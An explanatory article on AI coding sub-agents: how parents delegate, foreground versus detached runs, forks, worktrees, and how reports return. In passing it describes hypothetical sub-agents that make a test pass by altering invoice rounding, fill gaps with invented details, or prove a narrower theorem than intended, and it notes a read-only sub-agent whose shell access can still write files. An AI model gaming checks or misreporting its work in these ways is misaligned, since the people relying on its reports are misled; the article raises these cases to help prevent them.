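# Sub-agents: foreground and detached execution, and how results return to the parent agent

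## What a sub-agent is and what it receives from its parent

A sub-agent is an AI agent that another AI agent, its parent, starts in order to carry out one task. Some writers call the parent the main agent, lead, supervisor or orchestrator. The parent builds on whatever the sub-agent reports at the end. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programs for software work, support sub-agents, as do some research systems in mathematics and physics. The parent can wait for the report (foreground execution) or continue with other work in the meantime (detached execution). In both modes, the sub-agent works from a message the parent wrote for it, usually with no record of the conversation that led to its task.

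### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. On its own, a model only continues text. A program turns it into an agent by sending it a conversation and descriptions of tools, such as a tool that reads files or one that runs commands. The model replies with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

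*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) uses much the same definition. It describes a team of agents that translated a theorem about quantum states into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each agent was a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that set its role) and a fixed set of tools, and it ran until it reported completion, failure or a partial result.

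The harness is the program around the model, such as Claude Code or Codex. The model only writes requests, which the harness runs or refuses. The harness also starts sub-agents, delivers messages and enforces permissions. So when a sub-agent lacks a tool or an instruction, the cause is often how the harness assembled the sub-agent's conversation rather than the model's ability.

Every model also has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The loop sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so each file the agent reads and each log it prints takes up space in the window until the harness removes it, typically by replacing older exchanges with a summary. Lu and colleagues found that no model's window could hold their source papers, the growing proof library and the plan of the proof together, so they split the work into many bounded sessions.

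An agent can run into trouble well before its context window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a May 2026 guide to the feature in Codex, describes two related problems. "Context pollution" means that useful information gets buried under noisy intermediate output, and "context rot" means that performance declines as less relevant details fill the conversation. Sub-agents exist largely to address these problems by keeping the noise in a separate window.

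### Starting a sub-agent is a tool call

A parent agent starts a sub-agent with a tool call, the same way it reads a file. In Claude Code the tool is called Agent (Task before version 2.1.63). In the Agents API, the service through which developers run OpenAI's agents from their own programs, the harness supplies tools for creating, messaging, waiting for and interrupting sub-agents. OpenAI tells developers not to declare these tools themselves.

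Suppose a person asks Claude Code to check a website's login code for security holes, and the parent decides to delegate. It writes a call that names a type of sub-agent, such as "code-reviewer", and includes a task message describing the job in ordinary prose. The harness looks up the definition of that type. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a definition is a short text file with a name, a description of when to use the sub-agent and, optionally, a list of tools and a model; the body of the file becomes the system prompt. The harness opens a new conversation, puts the system prompt and the task message into it, and starts the loop. The sub-agent reads files and runs searches in its own window, then writes a final message, the report. Only this report enters the parent's conversation, not the files the sub-agent opened.

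The harness runs a sub-agent on the model the parent named in the call. If the parent didn't name one, the harness uses the model in the sub-agent's definition, then a setting on the user's machine, and finally the parent's own model. A sub-agent inherits its parent's tools unless its definition narrows the set, but Claude Code removes a few tools from nearly every sub-agent regardless, and some more from detached ones. It always removes the tool for asking the user a question from a newly started sub-agent, so a sub-agent with an ambiguous task can't ask what the user meant. Unless the session lets it message its parent, it has to choose an interpretation, or stop and describe the difficulty in its report.

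### What is in the new conversation

When a sub-agent starts fresh, the only content its parent passes to it is the text of the task message, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the guide for developers who build on Claude Code's machinery. The harness also adds some content, and it is easy to be wrong about what it adds.

A sub-agent's context includes the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which a team writes standing rules for the agent, such as how to run the tests. A "skill" (a package of instructions that an agent loads when it needs it) isn't included just because the parent has loaded it. The sub-agent also doesn't receive the "auto memory", the notes accumulated over the parent's sessions.

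A sub-agent can also start as a fork, with a copy of the whole conversation so far. The table compares the two ways a sub-agent can start in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation in late 2026.

| | Fresh start | Fork |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Task message | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation so far, including files and command output | No | Yes |
| System prompt | Its own, plus basic facts such as the working directory | The parent's |
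| CLAUDE.md files | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, as part of the conversation |
| State of the Git repository | A new snapshot, with exceptions | As the conversation has it |
| Skills | Those its definition preloads; it can usually load others | Those the parent has loaded |
| Auto memory and the user's chosen output style | No | Yes |
| Tools | Per its definition, fewer if detached | Exactly the parent's |
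| Model | Per the call, definition or default | The parent's |
| Prompt cache | Separate | Shared with the parent |

The exceptions are mostly two built-in types, Explore and Plan, which search and read code without changing it. Claude Code starts them without the CLAUDE.md files or the Git snapshot to keep them quick and cheap. Anthropic argues that most rules needn't reach the sub-agent because the parent still has them when it reads the results. That is reasonable for a rule about how to format code, but not for one about where to look. Anthropic's own example is a rule to ignore the `vendor/` directory, which has no effect on an Explore sub-agent unless the request repeats it.

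A fresh sub-agent shares its parent's disk and can open any file the parent opened, provided it has a reason to. But a sub-agent's definition can also specify an isolated copy of the repository, which Claude Code makes by default from the project's default branch, not from the commit the parent is working on. If a parent working on a feature branch sends an isolated sub-agent to "review the changes", the sub-agent's copy may not contain them.

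### Fresh start or fork

Anthropic recommends a fork when any other sub-agent would need too much background to be useful, or when several attempts should start from the same point. As with a fresh sub-agent, a fork's tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, and only its final result returns to the parent.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of giving a fork the parent's whole conversation. A provider can keep the processed form of the start of a request for a while and charge less when a later request starts with identical text. A fork's first request starts exactly as the parent's did, so it reuses the parent's cache, and Anthropic concludes that a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent "for tasks that need the same context". The comparison can change when a task doesn't need that context. Suppose the parent's conversation has reached 120,000 tokens (a token is a few characters of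 text) and the job is to find every place that calls one function. A fresh sub-agent can do this with a small fraction of that text, while a fork carries all 120,000 tokens through every step. Cached text is cheaper than new text, but it still costs something and takes up space in the context window.

The table shows some other drawbacks of forking. A fork uses the parent's model and tools, so it can't run on a cheaper model or be limited to read-only tools. It also starts with any clutter in the parent's context. For some jobs, inheriting that context is probably a disadvantage even without the clutter. A fork that reviews the parent's work, for example, has already seen the parent's reasons for it, and most people would prefer a reviewer who hadn't.

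The one large risk of a fresh start is that the parent will leave out an instruction the sub-agent needs. The parent has to notice what the sub-agent will need from the parent's conversation and write it down. Lu and colleagues, who call the parent the orchestrator, took a middle course. Their sub-agents couldn't see the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator could attach selected notes to the task message. These included a style guide, a list of statements already found to be false (with the counterexamples), and a memo from an earlier agent that had searched the library for usable results. The orchestrator also told each sub-agent which files to edit and which only to read.

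Their project illustrates how much supplied material can matter, though there people supplied it to agents, rather than a parent agent to its sub-agents. Without any literature, the agents proved the simplest case of the theorem, by an unusual route. A review article alone was not enough for the rest, and they recovered the general case only after the physicists gave them the primary papers. In an early round, the agents also added an assumption that made the proof easier. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct, but the theorem it proved was narrower than the one the physicists wanted. Lu and colleagues say such errors take the most work to correct, since many later results already rested on the assumption. They don't trace this error to a faulty task message, but an incomplete message can be expected to cause errors of this kind, and a checker that tests only whether the work is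 valid won't catch them.

### One job, two task messages

Take an invented case. A person and a parent agent have been working on a shop's billing program. Some partial refunds come out one cent short. The two have established that this began when the program switched from decimal amounts to whole cents, and they have looked through the tax code and found nothing wrong there. The person has also mentioned that the layout of the invoices must not change, because an accountant's software reads them. Now the parent wants a fresh sub-agent to find the cause. A weak task message would be:

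> Find the bug that makes refunds wrong and report back.

A good one might run:

> Partial refunds in `billing/` sometimes come out one cent short. To reproduce this, run `pytest tests/test_refunds.py -k partial`. The test expects 14.99 and gets 14.98. The fault appeared when we moved from decimal amounts to whole cents (commit 4e1b7). We have ruled out `tax.py`. Find the line where the cent gets lost, but don't edit any files. Any fix you suggest must leave the invoice layout unchanged, because outside software reads it. Report the file and line, the cause in two or three sentences, and any other place with the same pattern. If the test passes for you, stop and report what you ran.

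The weak message leaves the sub-agent to guess what "wrong" means, and a billing program may have several faults that fit the description. The sub-agent will probably search the tax code again. It also can't tell whether to fix the bug or only find it, and many models will fix a bug if they have an editing tool. The most serious omission is the invoice layout, because the code may not show that an accountant depends on it. The sub-agent could make the test pass by changing how the invoice rounds amounts, then report in good faith that it had fixed the problem.

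A CLAUDE.md file would cover part of this, the test command for instance. It wouldn't cover what the person said twenty minutes ago.

OpenAI writes that a task should have a clear question and an expected result. In the Codex guide, it adds that a request for several sub-agents should explain how to divide the work, whether to wait for all of them, and what to return. In one of its examples, the main agent has two sets of release notes to summarise and gives one to each sub-agent. The instructions limit each sub-agent to its own set of notes and forbid it to invent missing details. Without that last instruction, a sub-agent that found a gap in the notes could fill it with a plausible guess and still satisfy the rest of the instructions.

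When a sub-agent returns an odd report, the user can read the task message to see what it left out. This may now be harder in Codex. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a change of 5 June 2026 encrypts the message between parent and sub-agent in the newer version of Codex's multi-agent system, and that OpenAI's servers decrypt it, so the user's machine never holds a readable copy. This evidence is weak because it comes from one independent blog. But OpenAI itself warns that, in the Agents API, the records of coordination between agents can omit what the messages contained.

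### Reasons to delegate, and reasons not to

The usual reason to use a sub-agent is to keep long output out of the parent's context window. A test suite may print thousands of lines when the parent needs only the names of four failing tests. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for running tests, fetching documentation and going through log files, all tasks that produce much more text than the parent needs. Long reports reduce the saving, and Anthropic warns that many sub-agents returning detailed results can still use up much of the parent's window.

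Three independent jobs of four, six and ten minutes take twenty minutes one after another, but about ten in parallel. OpenAI gives the example of a document of several million tokens, which Codex can split into smaller problems whose results fit in one conversation. OpenAI recommends starting with jobs that mostly read, and taking more care with jobs that write, because agents that edit code at the same time interfere with each other. Sub-agents in the Agents API have separate context windows but share one file system with the main agent. In Claude Code, each sub-agent can have its own copy of the repository. Lu and colleagues gave parallel sub-agents different files to edit, but nothing enforced this separation.

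Delegation also lets a person give an agent fewer tools. A sub-agent that can only read and search can't damage the documents it is reviewing. But removing the editing tools may not be enough. One of Anthropic's sample definitions, "safe-researcher", leaves out the tools for editing and writing files but keeps the command line, which can also write to files unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) prevents it. Anthropic's sample for database work is a better example to follow. It uses a small script to check each command before it runs and block any that contains a word such as DELETE or UPDATE.

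A sub-agent can run on a cheaper model than its parent. In its Codex documentation of September 2026, OpenAI recommends `gpt-5.6` for demanding sub-agents and the lighter `gpt-5.6-terra` for exploration and for reading large files. Lu and colleagues settled on using the most capable and expensive models for proof writing, since an error there spreads into everything that depends on it, and cheap models for searching and tidying, where a failed attempt costs little to repeat. In the pattern they used most often, an inexpensive scout searched the existing library before an expensive agent attempted the proof. Proof writing and orchestration accounted for most of the $20,206 that the models cost in the interactive sessions.

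Each sub-agent does its own reading and reasoning, and OpenAI says that workflows with sub-agents use more tokens than comparable runs with one agent.

The parent should do the work itself when the job is small, when each step depends on the one before, or when the person will want to go back and forth over the result. It should also plan, write and test a single feature itself, because every phase draws on the same background and the parent would have to repeat most of it to a fresh sub-agent. Delegating can also be slower, since a fresh sub-agent may spend its first minutes finding out what the parent already has in its context window. For questions about something already in the conversation, Anthropic points users to a separate command that answers from the conversation and uses no tools.

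### Handoffs, teams and separate sessions

People often use the same words for several other arrangements that involve more than one agent. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another. For example, a customer-service agent might recognize a question about an invoice and hand over to a billing agent, which then talks to the customer directly. The first agent gets no report back and may have no further involvement. With a sub-agent, the parent keeps the conversation, reads the sub-agent's report and decides what to do with it.

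Sub-agents normally report only to the conversation that started them, according to Anthropic's comparison of the options, whereas members of an agent team can message each other directly. In a team, a lead plans and assigns the work, and in most set-ups the teammates share a task list. Claude Code has agent teams as an experimental feature that is off by default.

A person can also open several sessions and give each one a job. These sessions report to the person, who does the coordinating that a parent agent would otherwise do. Claude Code can let the sessions pass findings to one another, but that doesn't make one the parent of another.

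These categories are less distinct in Claude Code than in the definitions. Some sub-agents have a messaging tool and start with a list of the other named agents they can write to. In an interactive session with teams switched on, a sub-agent that Claude starts with a name normally launches as a teammate instead. For most purposes, the categories can be told apart by who gets the result and who is in charge of the conversation afterwards.

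### When Claude Code and Codex delegate unasked

Claude Code delegates to sub-agents on its own initiative, based on the user's request, the current context and the descriptions of the available sub-agents. Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "use proactively" to a description to encourage delegation. The descriptions take up room in the parent's context window, and Claude Code shows a warning when those of the user's own sub-agents exceed 15,000 tokens in total. Since version 2.1.302, Claude can also start forks unasked by default. Users can prevent all of this by denying Claude the Agent tool.

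OpenAI's documentation changed during the year on when Codex starts a sub-agent. While the feature was experimental, the documentation said Codex would decide automatically. Sub-agents became generally available on 16 March 2026, when the developer Simon Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* described them as very similar to Claude Code's. The two products soon differed on automatic starts. OpenAI's documentation had ruled them out by May, and the June version of its *Subagents* page still said Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks.

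The September documentation loosens the rule slightly. Codex on a user's own machine now delegates when the user asks, or when an applicable skill or AGENTS.md file (a project's instruction file, like CLAUDE.md) calls for it. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted product for longer tasks, needs an explicit request at most settings. At the highest setting, Ultra, it may delegate without being asked when parallel agents would clearly improve speed or quality.

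The two coding tools therefore still differ, but less than they did in June. A request for sub-agents in Codex no longer has to come from the user. It can also come from the project's AGENTS.md, which someone else may have written months earlier, so a newcomer who opens the project and types an ordinary question can find several sub-agents working on the answer.

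## Running a sub-agent in the foreground or detached

In foreground execution, the harness responds to the tool call that started the sub-agent with the sub-agent's report, once the sub-agent has finished. In detached execution, the harness immediately returns a task ID, and the report comes later. During 2026, the usual mode shifted from foreground to detached. In an ordinary Claude Code session, the parent now can't run a sub-agent in the foreground unless the user changes a setting.

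### An open tool call, or a task ID

Suppose a parent agent is preparing a new release of a program and wants a sub-agent to review its security, which takes nine minutes. In the foreground, this happens:

1. The parent's model writes the tool call.
2. The harness starts the sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent works for nine minutes. The parent's conversation now ends in a tool call without a result, and the harness doesn't send it to the model in that state.
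4. The sub-agent writes its report, and the harness enters it as the result of the open call.
5. The harness sends the conversation to the parent's model, which reads the report and writes its next step.

The parent doesn't run during step 3. A model computes only when it gets a request, so the wait uses no tokens, however long it lasts. But the person has to wait too. *Running Subagents in the Background*, an April 2026 post from LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, gives the example of a sub-agent that takes an hour. The parent can't respond to the person again until that hour is over. If the sub-agent heads in the wrong direction after five minutes, the parent can't correct it.

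A detached run begins with the same two steps. Then it goes differently:

3. The harness answers the tool call immediately with a task ID.
4. The harness sends the conversation to the parent's model, which can do other work, talk to the user or start more sub-agents.
5. Nine minutes after the start, the sub-agent finishes. Depending on the product, the harness notifies the parent or keeps the report until the parent asks for it.

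For those nine minutes, the parent's conversation contains a tool result with no findings, which a model could mistake for a sign that the review is done. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles this by having Claude wait for the completion notification before it tells the user what a sub-agent found. If the user asks earlier, Claude replies that the sub-agent is still running.

Foreground execution also enforces an order. A parent that waits for a security review can't publish the release before reading the review, because the harness doesn't run the parent's model until the review returns. With a detached review, the parent could publish first unless its own judgment or a permission rule prevents it.

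### Parallel waiting

A model can write several tool calls in one reply. If they all start foreground sub-agents, a harness can run the sub-agents at the same time while the parent waits, and send the conversation back to the parent once every call has its result.

A parent agent can run several foreground sub-agents in parallel if its harness allows it, although LangChain counts a lack of concurrency among the faults of foreground sub-agents. Codex, as OpenAI described it in May 2026, starts several agents in parallel, waits until all the requested results are available, and then gives one consolidated response. In OpenAI's sample prompt, the user asks for six reviews of one set of code changes (security, bugs, test flakiness and so on), with one agent for each, and tells Codex to wait for all of them. An experimental Codex tool starts one sub-agent per spreadsheet row, waits for the whole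 batch and writes the results to a new file.

The parent resumes when the slowest sub-agent finishes. A report that is ready after four minutes goes unread until then, and one stuck sub-agent can hold up all the others. The spreadsheet tool therefore limits each sub-agent to 30 minutes unless the user sets a different limit.

### The release, timed three ways

The release needs five pieces of work. Sub-agents can run the tests (12 minutes), write the changelog (4) and review security (9). The parent writes an upgrade guide (6) and finally integrates everything into the release (2). The durations are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

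Let *S* be the sum of the sub-agents' times, *L* the longest of them, *p* the time for the parent's own work, and *m* the time for integration. Here *S* is 25, *L* is 12, *p* is 6, and *m* is 2.

| Way of running | Formula | Time for the release |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One at a time | *S* + *p* + *m* | 25 + 6 + 2 = 33 minutes |
| Parallel waiting | *L* + *p* + *m* | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 minutes |
| Detached | max(*L*, *p*) + *m* | 12 + 2 = 14 minutes |

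In parallel waiting, the changelog and the security review finish while the tests are still running, so the parent waits only the 12 minutes that the tests take. It then writes its guide. In the detached case, the parent writes the guide during the first six minutes, while the sub-agents work, and has nothing to do from minute 6 to minute 12. Integration can't start until both the sub-agents and the parent have finished, so the time before it starts is max(*L*, *p*), the larger of the two times.

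Subtracting the third formula from the second gives the gain of detached execution over parallel waiting:

*L* + *p* − max(*L*, *p*) = min(*L*, *p*)

Detaching saves the smaller of the two times, here six minutes, so it can never save more time than the parent's useful work in the meantime would take. If someone had already written the upgrade guide, both ways would take 14 minutes, and the only advantage of detaching would be that the person could still talk to the parent.

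Fourteen minutes is the best case. It assumes that the sub-agents don't slow each other down, that the parent acts on the last report immediately, and that all three sub-agents can run at once. Harnesses limit how many can do so. Codex allowed six open agent threads by default in May 2026. In Claude Code, an attempt to start another sub-agent fails by default when 20 are already running, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. LangChain warns that on a developer's own machine, a parent with three sub-agents needs four worker slots, including one for itself, and that further launches queue when the slots run out. If the release had room for only two sub-agents at a time, the changelog and the security review would have to run one after the other, taking 13 minutes in total, and the detached total would rise to 15.

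The best case also assumes that no report invalidates what the parent has done in the meantime. Suppose the upgrade guide tells users to run a certain command to convert their data, and the tests show that the command fails. The report arrives at minute 12. The parent, which finished the guide at minute 6, now has to write it again:

12 (tests) + 6 (second guide) + 2 (integration) = 20 minutes

That is the same time parallel waiting would have taken, and the parent would then have written the guide only once, using the test results. The six minutes of rework cancelled the whole gain, and the user paid for two guides.

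The release time depends a lot on when the parent learns of a problem. If the security review had found the same problem at minute 9, the parent could have rewritten the guide while the tests were still running and finished the release at minute 17. Learning of a problem from the changelog at minute 4 would have added no time, because the parent could have started over and finished by minute 10. A slow sub-agent is risky when its result can invalidate the parent's own work.

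Detaching can still be worthwhile when the work might need redoing. If there is a one in four chance that the tests will spoil the guide, the expected time is 14 + 6 × 0.25, or 15.5 minutes, well under 20. Detaching stops being worthwhile when recovery takes longer than the original work and is needed often. If undoing and rewriting took ten minutes, detaching would break even at a 60% chance of rework. If the parent had already published the guide, time would no longer be the right measure of the harm.

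### Five tools for a detached task

A parent agent that keeps working while a detached sub-agent runs can't see the sub-agent's work, so it needs a way to refer to it. LangChain's harness, Deep Agents, gives the parent five tools linked by the task ID, which LangChain describes as follows.

| Tool | What it does |
| :- | :- |
| `start_async_task` | Starts a sub-agent on a server and returns a task ID at once |
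| `check_async_task` | Returns the current status, and the result if the sub-agent has succeeded |
| `update_async_task` | Sends the sub-agent new instructions under the same task ID |
| `cancel_async_task` | Stops the current run and marks the task as cancelled |
| `list_async_tasks` | Returns all the tasks with their current statuses |

The server stores a sub-agent's conversation as a thread, and a run is one stretch of work on that thread. The task ID is the thread's ID, so it stays valid when the parent changes the sub-agent's instructions, because each update starts a new run on the same thread.

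A task's status is "pending" when its latest run is queued and "waiting" when the sub-agent has paused for input or an approval. LangChain treats "success", "error" and "cancelled" as final, and the list tool returns these statuses from memory while it queries the server for the others. The conversation can still continue after "success". LangChain suggests that a sub-agent with a question for its parent should end its run and put the question in the result. The parent then answers with an update, which starts the next run on the same thread.

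By default, an update makes the server stop the sub-agent's current run. The sub-agent then starts again with its whole conversation so far plus the new instruction. A developer can instead choose "enqueue", a beta feature in late 2026, which lets the current run finish before the new one starts.

In the release example, suppose the user mentions after three minutes that the old payment code is going to be deleted. The parent should interrupt the security review, since any more time spent on that code is wasted. If the user instead asks for a look at the new upload page as well, the instruction can wait in the queue, because interrupting would only break off the check in progress. But if the current run pauses to ask for approval before the queued run has started, the queued run starts anyway and the server drops the approval request. Updating a task that is already waiting for approval also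 drops its request.

In Claude Code, the parent corrects a running sub-agent by writing to it with the SendMessage tool. The sub-agent reads the message as it works and treats it as normal direction for the task. It used to be unable to read messages during a long command. Since 3 November 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026), the harness moves the running command to the background when a message arrives, so the sub-agent can read the message sooner while the command keeps running. People can also open a sub-agent's transcript and type instructions into it, whereas in Codex they ask the parent to redirect or stop a sub-agent.

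All of this depends on the model using the tools sensibly, and LangChain's troubleshooting advice describes three ways that can fail. Some parent agents call the check tool repeatedly right after starting a task, which is worse than waiting in the foreground because every check is another request to the model. Some repeat a status from earlier in the conversation without checking that it is still current. Others shorten the task ID, so the server can't find the task. LangChain adds instructions against all three to the parent's system prompt. If a model still shortens IDs, LangChain suggests a stricter instruction or a different model.

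IDs can also get lost in a long conversation, because the summary that replaces older messages in a full context window may omit a string of random characters. LangChain therefore stores each task's ID, status and times outside the message history, where the list tool can retrieve them after any number of summaries. In Claude Code, a parent can address some sub-agents by name, which is easier to remember than an ID, but a newer sub-agent can take over the name. If that happens, the harness blocks the message and reports which agent now has the name.

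### Moving a foreground run to the background

A user can move a sub-agent to the background after it has started. In Claude Code, pressing Ctrl+B while Claude waits for a sub-agent does this and lets Claude resume. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, uses the same shortcut. The switch doesn't affect the sub-agent, which keeps working in its own conversation. In the parent's conversation, the harness closes the open tool call without including a report.

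Cognition says that once a sub-agent moves to the background, its result no longer feeds into what the parent is currently doing. If the parent was holding the release until it had read the security review, pressing Ctrl+B removes that hold. The person can work with the parent again and is notified when the review is complete, but it's a good idea to tell the parent which steps still depend on the review. In Devin, the person can also bring a background sub-agent to the foreground by selecting it in a panel and pressing F. Its output then appears in the session.

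Claude Code removes more of a sub-agent's tools when it runs in the background than when it runs in the foreground. A background sub-agent can still read, search and edit files, run commands, use the web, load skills and send messages, and it keeps all the tools from connected outside services. It loses, for example, the tool that lists other agents and sessions it could message. Ordinary background sub-agents also lose the tools for scheduling jobs and managing the session's task list, though members of an agent team keep them.

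The probable reason is that a background sub-agent runs at the same time as its parent. Several of the missing tools affect the whole session, so a background sub-agent could use them to change the schedule or the task list while the parent is working from it. A foreground sub-agent avoids this problem because the parent waits while it runs. This doesn't explain every omission, since until version 2.1.280 background sub-agents also lacked the code navigation tool, which doesn't change anything. Some tools may just have been left out as a precaution.

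Claude Code removes the tools without an error message unless none are left. A sub-agent that was tested in the foreground may therefore behave differently in the background with no indication why. Forks are unaffected because they inherit exactly the parent's tools. A sub-agent that first ran in the foreground also keeps its full set when the parent resumes it in the background.

### Two agents, one set of files

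A single foreground sub-agent never works on the files at the same time as its parent, because the parent is waiting for it to finish. When the parent waits for several sub-agents running in parallel, they can interfere with each other's work. In detached execution, the parent keeps working, so it can interfere too.

The most obvious accident is a lost edit, in which two agents read the same file, one saves a change, and the other saves its own version over it. This has become a little easier in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) notes that on newer models Claude can overwrite an existing file without reading it first in that session.

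Changing files can also cause problems when only one agent writes. In the release example, the tests run for 12 minutes. If the parent changes a default setting at minute 5, some tests run against the old code and some against the new, so the report doesn't describe any single version of the program. The release may be broken even if all the tests pass.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own working copy, which the version-control system Git supports through worktrees. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* defines a worktree as a separate directory with its own files and branch that shares the project's history with the main copy. A user can tell Claude to use worktrees for its agents or add `isolation: worktree` to a sub-agent's definition. Anthropic recommends worktrees when tasks touch the same files. A sub-agent that only reads can usually do without one, as long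 as nobody changes the files it is reading.

Besides asking the sub-agent to stay in its worktree, Claude Code blocks file edits aimed at the main copy, commands that run there, and commands that point Git back to it. It also refuses a command if it can't tell from the text whether every Git operation in it would stay inside the worktree. For PowerShell commands on Windows, it checks only where they run. If the sub-agent finishes without changing anything, Claude Code deletes the worktree. Otherwise the worktree stays on disk, and the periodic clean-up won't delete it while it contains uncommitted or unpushed work.

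A worktree starts from the project's default branch unless the user changes this, so a sub-agent told to test the release could report success for code that won't be released. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` makes new worktrees start from the parent's current commit. They still won't include the parent's uncommitted edits, so the parent should commit those first.

A worktree also starts without the program's dependencies installed. Files that Git ignores, such as a local file of passwords and settings, are absent unless the project lists them in `.worktreeinclude`. Setup may add a few minutes to the 12-minute test run.

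Worktrees postpone conflicts between edits until the branches are merged, which in the release example happens during the two minutes of integration. Git reports a conflict when two branches have changed the same lines, but not when one sub-agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, so the parent should run the tests again after merging. Worktrees also separate only files, so two test suites that write to the same local database will interfere with each other even when they run from separate directories.

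### How waiting became the exception in 2026

LangChain added detached sub-agents to its harness on 7 April 2026. LangChain's *Deep Agents v0.5* (2026) explains that blocking mattered little while sub-agents ran for seconds, but became a bottleneck once they spent minutes doing research or analyzing large amounts of code. The announcement called the new mode "fire-and-forget". Nine days later, a longer post from the company called it "fire-and-steer" instead, which fits the five tools better. LangChain kept foreground sub-agents for short, focused tasks, and a developer can give one parent both kinds.

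On 1 July, Anthropic made the background the default for sub-agents in version 2.1.198 of Claude Code. Anthropic's release note, *v2.1.198*, adds that the change had previously been rolling out gradually, so some users had it earlier. At that point the parent could still choose the foreground, and according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), Claude did so when it needed a sub-agent's result before continuing.

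Claude lost that choice in stages, as a side effect of fork mode. This feature lets Claude start forks without being asked, and while it is on, Claude can't wait for a sub-agent in an interactive session. Anthropic turned fork mode on by default for interactive terminal sessions in mid-August, with version 2.1.232. On 16 October, it extended this restriction to the desktop app and the VS Code editor extension, where Claude had until then chosen between the modes. According to that day's changelog entry, there is an exception for sub-agents in those two programs, which wait by default for any sub-agents they start.

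The loss is smaller than it sounds, because a parent that needs the security review first can end its turn and continue when the completion notification arrives. In the release example, this takes as long as foreground execution would, and the user can ask questions in the meantime. But under the July rule, once Claude had chosen the foreground, the harness enforced the wait until the report came. Since then, the model has had to judge at every step whether to wait, which matters most when the next step is hard to undo, such as publishing.

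Users who want to restore the enforced wait can set `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to `0`, restart Claude Code and ask Claude to wait for the report. Claude then no longer starts forks on its own, but users can still start them by command. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` also makes Claude wait for its sub-agents, but it disables background commands and Ctrl+B too. Neither setting is necessary for scripts that run Claude Code unattended or for programs built on its developer kit, where Claude can still wait on its own judgment or when instructed to. The exception is a sub-agent whose definition contains `background: true`, which stays in the background even when Claude asks to wait.

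## How a finished result reaches the parent

Normally only the report reaches the parent, while the rest of the sub-agent's work stays in its own transcript. Anthropic says that Claude Code keeps each transcript in a separate file, that summarising the parent's conversation doesn't affect these files, and that they are deleted after 30 days by default. Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* for the Hermes agent limits a result to 32,000 characters and leaves out the transcript and the model's hidden reasoning.

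### What a short report leaves out

Take the nine-minute security review from the release example, with invented figures. The sub-agent opens 60 files of about 1,500 tokens each, runs 25 searches that return 400 tokens each, and writes 8,000 tokens of notes along the way:

60 × 1,500 + 25 × 400 + 8,000 = 108,000 tokens

The sub-agent's report has 600 tokens, while its full transcript has 108,000. The harness resends the parent's whole conversation at every step, so returning only the report saves tokens each time. Over the parent's next 40 steps, the report adds 24,000 input tokens. The full transcript would have added 4.32 million, though most would have been billed at the lower price for cached text.

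Much of the lost evidence concerns what the sub-agent didn't find. Suppose the report lists two faults and calls the rest of the upload code sound. But the sub-agent opened only 60 of the 85 files, and one of its searches returned nothing because it had misspelled a directory name. The parent can check the two faults because the report gives a file and line for each. It can't check that the rest of the code is sound without repeating the review. A list of what the sub-agent checked and skipped may add 50 tokens to the report, but it's worth requesting in the task message.

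The parent can also resume a finished sub-agent to ask a follow-up question. When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code gives the parent its ID. The resumed sub-agent still has its earlier tool calls and results, so it can check which files it skipped. The built-in Explore and Plan types run once and return no ID, so the parent can't resume them. This is a drawback for Explore, because it is meant for searching, and searches often find nothing.

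### Prose, fields and files

Most reports are written in prose, which lets a sub-agent express doubt or mention a problem nobody asked about. But a program can't reliably sort or count findings written this way. Structured fields, such as `file`, `line` and `severity`, make that possible and let the harness reject a report with a missing field. An unexpected finding may not fit any of these fields, so a free-text field for remarks is useful.

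*Agents as tools*, a guide from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes a system that stores a sub-agent's full structured output separately from a short summary meant for display. The tool returns the summary to the parent's model, so the developer has to put anything the model needs for its next step into the summary. In Cloudflare's example, a sub-agent extracts rows into a database and its summary is "Extraction complete", which indicates only that the work has ended.

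In Docker's agent software, the call that starts a sub-agent has an optional `expected_output` field, where the parent can describe the format it wants (*Background Agents Tool*). The description is in ordinary language, so it guides the sub-agent, but a program can't use it to check the report precisely.

When a result is long, such as a 5,000-row table or a long draft, the sub-agent can write it to a file and put only the path in its report. The parent then opens the part it needs. This works well if the parent can reach the file and nobody changes it in the meantime. A path into the sub-agent's own worktree may stop working if someone deletes the worktree. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, would reveal a later change. Nous Research attaches a hash to each result, though not specifically for files.

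### Five delivery routes

A turn is everything an agent does from receiving a message to finishing its reply, often including many tool calls. Between turns the parent is idle, and its model receives no new input until something starts another turn.

| Route | Who acts first | When the parent's model sees the result | If the parent is idle | If the parent is in the middle of a turn |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
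| Return value of a foreground call | The harness, when the sub-agent ends | In its next request | Doesn't arise, since the open call holds the turn | The turn resumes with the report |
| Polling with a task ID | The parent, with a check | In the answer to the first check after the end | The result stays in storage | The parent gets it only if it checks |
| Wait call with a time limit | The parent, with a wait request | When the sub-agents end or time runs out | The result stays in storage | The turn pauses until the call returns |
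| Completion notification | The harness, when the sub-agent ends | Usually at the start of a turn | The harness may start a new turn | The message usually waits for the next turn |
| Webhook | The server, with a call to the application | Only if the application passes it on | The parent stays idle | The turn continues unchanged |

The return value is the simplest of these, because the parent can't miss it and has nothing to remember.

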